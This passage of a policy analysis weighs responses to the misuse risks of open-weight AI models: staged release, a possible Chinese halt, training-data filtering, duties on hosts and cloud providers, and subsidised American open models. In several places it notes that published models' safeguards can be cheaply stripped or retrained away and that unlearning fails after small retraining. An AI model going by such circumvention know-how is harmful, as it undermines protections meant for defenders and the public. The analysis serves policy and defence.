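The developer publishes a green model with ordinary documentation and suspends the release of a red one. It releases a yellow model in stages, first to vetted testers or through a hosted service. In an example from Tse and colleagues, Z.ai let chosen security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then opened its API, and published the weights last. That gave defenders some time, but Anthropic's researchers still usually got past the safeguards. The House committees estimate that removing such safeguards costs a few thousand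 dollars in computing.

The framework is voluntary, and the developer judges where the zones begin. Tse and colleagues treat the added risk as minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere, so once one company publishes a dangerous model, its rivals can justify publishing similar ones. To limit this, they ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but they can't make anyone act on the review.

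A delay by one company can still be worthwhile because it gives defenders a little more time with little loss of access. Suppose Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3 and a rival had published an equally capable model two months later. A hospital that needed seven months to put a fix in place, but had only six before attackers caught up, would then have had eight. Legitimate users would also have waited two months, but they could have used Kimi K3 in the meantime.

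### What Beijing may do

A decision by the Chinese government would matter much more, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Without Chinese models, the lag on the Progress Index at the start of December 2026 would have been nearly twice as long. It might have been longer still, since American developers can learn from what Chinese ones publish.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese officials can stop releases, so they evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and control. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

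Open release wins China users abroad, who may then buy Chinese cloud services, and it helps startups that have too few chips to serve many customers and train their next model at the same time. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end open release, because officials already watch the platforms a dissident would need to reach many people. A hacking threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to end it. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that China might judge models with risks like those of Mythos too dangerous to release, especially openly (Shen 2026).

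Uren also reported in July that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Anyone can download published weights, so such a restriction would amount to a ban on publishing them. Companies may also restrict access to their models somewhat for commercial reasons. The House committees note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

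Since those July reports, Z.ai and Moonshot have published GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so no general halt had begun by early December. A halt would give defenders more time than any of the American proposals. It would also reduce access the most, particularly for developers in poorer countries who build on Chinese models, although they would keep the copies they already have.

### Removing dangerous material before training

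Developers can filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, rates careful filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Further training can't simply bring back a skill the model never had, as it can with one the model has learned to hide. The studies that Tse and colleagues cite also found that filtering caused no loss on unrelated tasks. Attempts to make a trained model "unlearn" something have done much worse, and some failed after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples.

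Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time.

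According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro also seems to use the same base model as K3 and to differ mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could have removed material only from that later training, and the model kept whatever the base model had already learned about hacking. The encouraging studies mostly filtered the data before base training, so their results may not apply to K3.1 Pro. Someone with suitable exercises and enough computing power could probably train much of the missing skill back in. Moonshot also ran the test itself, before outsiders had the weights.

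Filtering training data probably works better against biological weapons than against hacking, because much of the danger in biology lies in specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out. Writing an exploit relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which customers want. This may explain why K3.1 Pro improved so much even without the cyberattack material. Users can also supply missing information by giving the model documents to read while it works.

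Filtering takes little access away from most people, though security teams lose some of the same model capabilities as attackers. Its main weakness is that an attacker can choose a model from a developer who didn't filter. Moonshot's filtering does little to hinder someone who can download GLM-5.3 instead.

### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

A law could require hosts to identify customers, monitor for misuse and close accounts, as the developers of closed models already do. Tse and colleagues suggest identity checks and monitoring at download sites and at the businesses that deploy models, which they consider the main points of control left after a release.

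Requiring hosts to monitor use suits near-frontier models because few people can run them at home. The middle estimate of near-frontier use with neither monitoring nor review was 2.5 trillion tokens a week, all of it through hosts. If hosts monitored effectively, that estimate would fall to zero, and lawful users would keep access to the models. Self-hosted use would remain unmonitored. The requirement would also apply to the next model, whoever released it.

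Cloud companies that rent out whole servers are a harder case, because they don't normally see what a customer types into a model. A duty on them would mostly mean checking who the customer is. The size at which the check applies would matter a lot:

| Check applies from | Kimi K3.1 Pro (16 chips) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (8 chips) | GLM-5.3 (about 4 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H200 chips | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
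| 8 H200 chips | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 4 H200 chips | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The figure for GLM-5.3 is based on the assumption that it is the same size as GLM-5.2, since Z.ai built both on the same base model. Any threshold above four chips would therefore miss the open model that has worried security researchers most. A threshold of four would also cover many universities and small companies. Sunbird AI, for example, would have had to identify itself to train Sunflower. That burden would be small if the check took minutes but serious if it took weeks.

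Opponents can fairly say that monitoring would drive away people who chose open models for privacy. Some would move to private servers, where nobody could see their requests. The fixed cost of compliance would also be harder for smaller hosts to bear than for Microsoft or Amazon. If only some countries adopted the duty, customers could use hosts elsewhere, unless routers such as OpenRouter refused to send requests to those hosts.

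If Hugging Face and similar sites removed models altered to stop refusing requests, casual users would find them harder to get, though copies would survive elsewhere. Tse and colleagues add that use restrictions often disappear when people upload derivative models. There is reasonable evidence, including the Concordia AI test, that hosts' filters can work, but no comparable evidence on whether a legal duty would make careless hosts use them.

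### American open models as a substitute

Several American groups would rather compete with Chinese models than ban them. They include the ATOM Project, the campaign for American open models behind *The ATOM Report*. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the think tank CSIS, that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. According to IANS, the House chairmen also want an American open-weight programme, because no American model yet matches the mix of price, performance and flexibility that draws companies to Chinese ones. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

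*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes three proposals. The government would promise to pay developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. Agencies that benefit from running their own models would prefer secure American open models to closed ones. Developers of closed models would sell American developers of open models the right to train on the closed models' answers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who meet its conditions from legal liability.

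Hedlin thinks the payments would have to reach tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion over five years would be $4 billion a year, more than three times the upper estimate of what open models were saving their users in 2025. Those savings have probably grown, and a government might also pay for independence from Chinese suppliers, but the programme would be hard to justify on savings alone.

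An American model on a private server is no better monitored than a Chinese one, and users can strip its refusals too. The payments would improve safety only if the standards required protections that survive retraining, and nobody has yet shown how to build these reliably. Selling the right to train on closed models' answers could add to the danger by helping open models catch up sooner, which would leave defenders less time. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic instead restricted features that others had used to copy Claude's abilities.

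Hedlin's diplomatic argument is more convincing. If both countries published near-frontier open models, they could make comparable promises about testing them, and China would have less reason to see an American safety proposal as an attack on its industry. This could make joint limits easier, though this is speculative. If only the United States stopped publishing, Chinese releases probably wouldn't slow, according to an article in Just Security.

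American models would widen access whatever their effect on safety, because developers could switch to them if they were good enough, as Sunbird AI partly did with Gemma.

### Help for the organisations that deploy models

Other proposals would help hospitals, schools and ministries check the models they use. The European think tank CFG wants governments to invest in safety infrastructure, standards and preparedness alongside open models. The Singapore Consensus now treats society's ability to withstand misuse as a separate research area, because preventing harm isn't enough once the weights are public.

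Open weights make some of this work easier to share. Every unaltered copy of a model is identical, so a country with few specialists can rely on another government's hacking or hijacking tests and spend its own money on questions that nobody else will answer, such as whether the model gives correct medical advice in Luganda. Other developers could reuse a test like Sunbird AI's, which has 3,100 professional translations, on later models at very little cost.

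In the middle estimate, half of the near-frontier use that no host monitors also has no review. Reducing that share from half to a quarter would cut the total use with neither safeguard as much as halving the unmonitored share would. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of those users are private individuals or criminals who would never ask for help. Better reviews would mostly prevent mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, and would do little against deliberate misuse.

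Few people oppose this kind of help, but some have reason to worry about who provides it. According to the Atlantic Council, Xi pledged in July to help developing countries build AI capacity, a day after 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives the weights away, sells the services around them and gains from the dependence that follows. Officials may be slow to reject a model if the country that supplies it also trained them to test models. Western governments that dislike this would have to offer their own training.

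### The responses side by side

The ratings below are judgements from the evidence above. The last column rates how well the evidence supports the effects listed in each row.

| Response | Use without safeguards | Access | If another developer releases a similar model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on Chinese models in federal and infrastructure work | Little change | Small loss, mainly switching costs | Covers it only if it is Chinese | Moderate on cost, weak on safety |
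| One developer withholds a model | Grows a few weeks or months later | Small, short loss | The benefit ends | Moderate, from release dates |
| China stops new open releases | Probably a large fall over time in near-frontier use | Large loss, worst in poorer countries | Depends mostly on American developers | Weak; no precedent |
| Filtering before base training | Same amount of use, but less dangerous | Small loss, mainly for researchers | Attackers switch to an unfiltered model | Good on durability, weak on hacking |
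| Filtering in later training, as Moonshot apparently did | Little change | Very small loss | Attackers switch to an unfiltered model | Weak; one company test |
| Duties on hosts | Potentially the largest fall in near-frontier use, but none on private servers | Some loss of privacy, higher costs for small hosts | Still works | Moderate on filters, weak on legal duties |
| American open models | Little change unless the safeguards survive retraining | Clear gain | Adds one more similar model | Moderate on access, weak on safety |
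| Help for deploying organisations | Fewer mistakes, little effect on criminals | Gain | Tests and skills carry over | Weak; few measured results |
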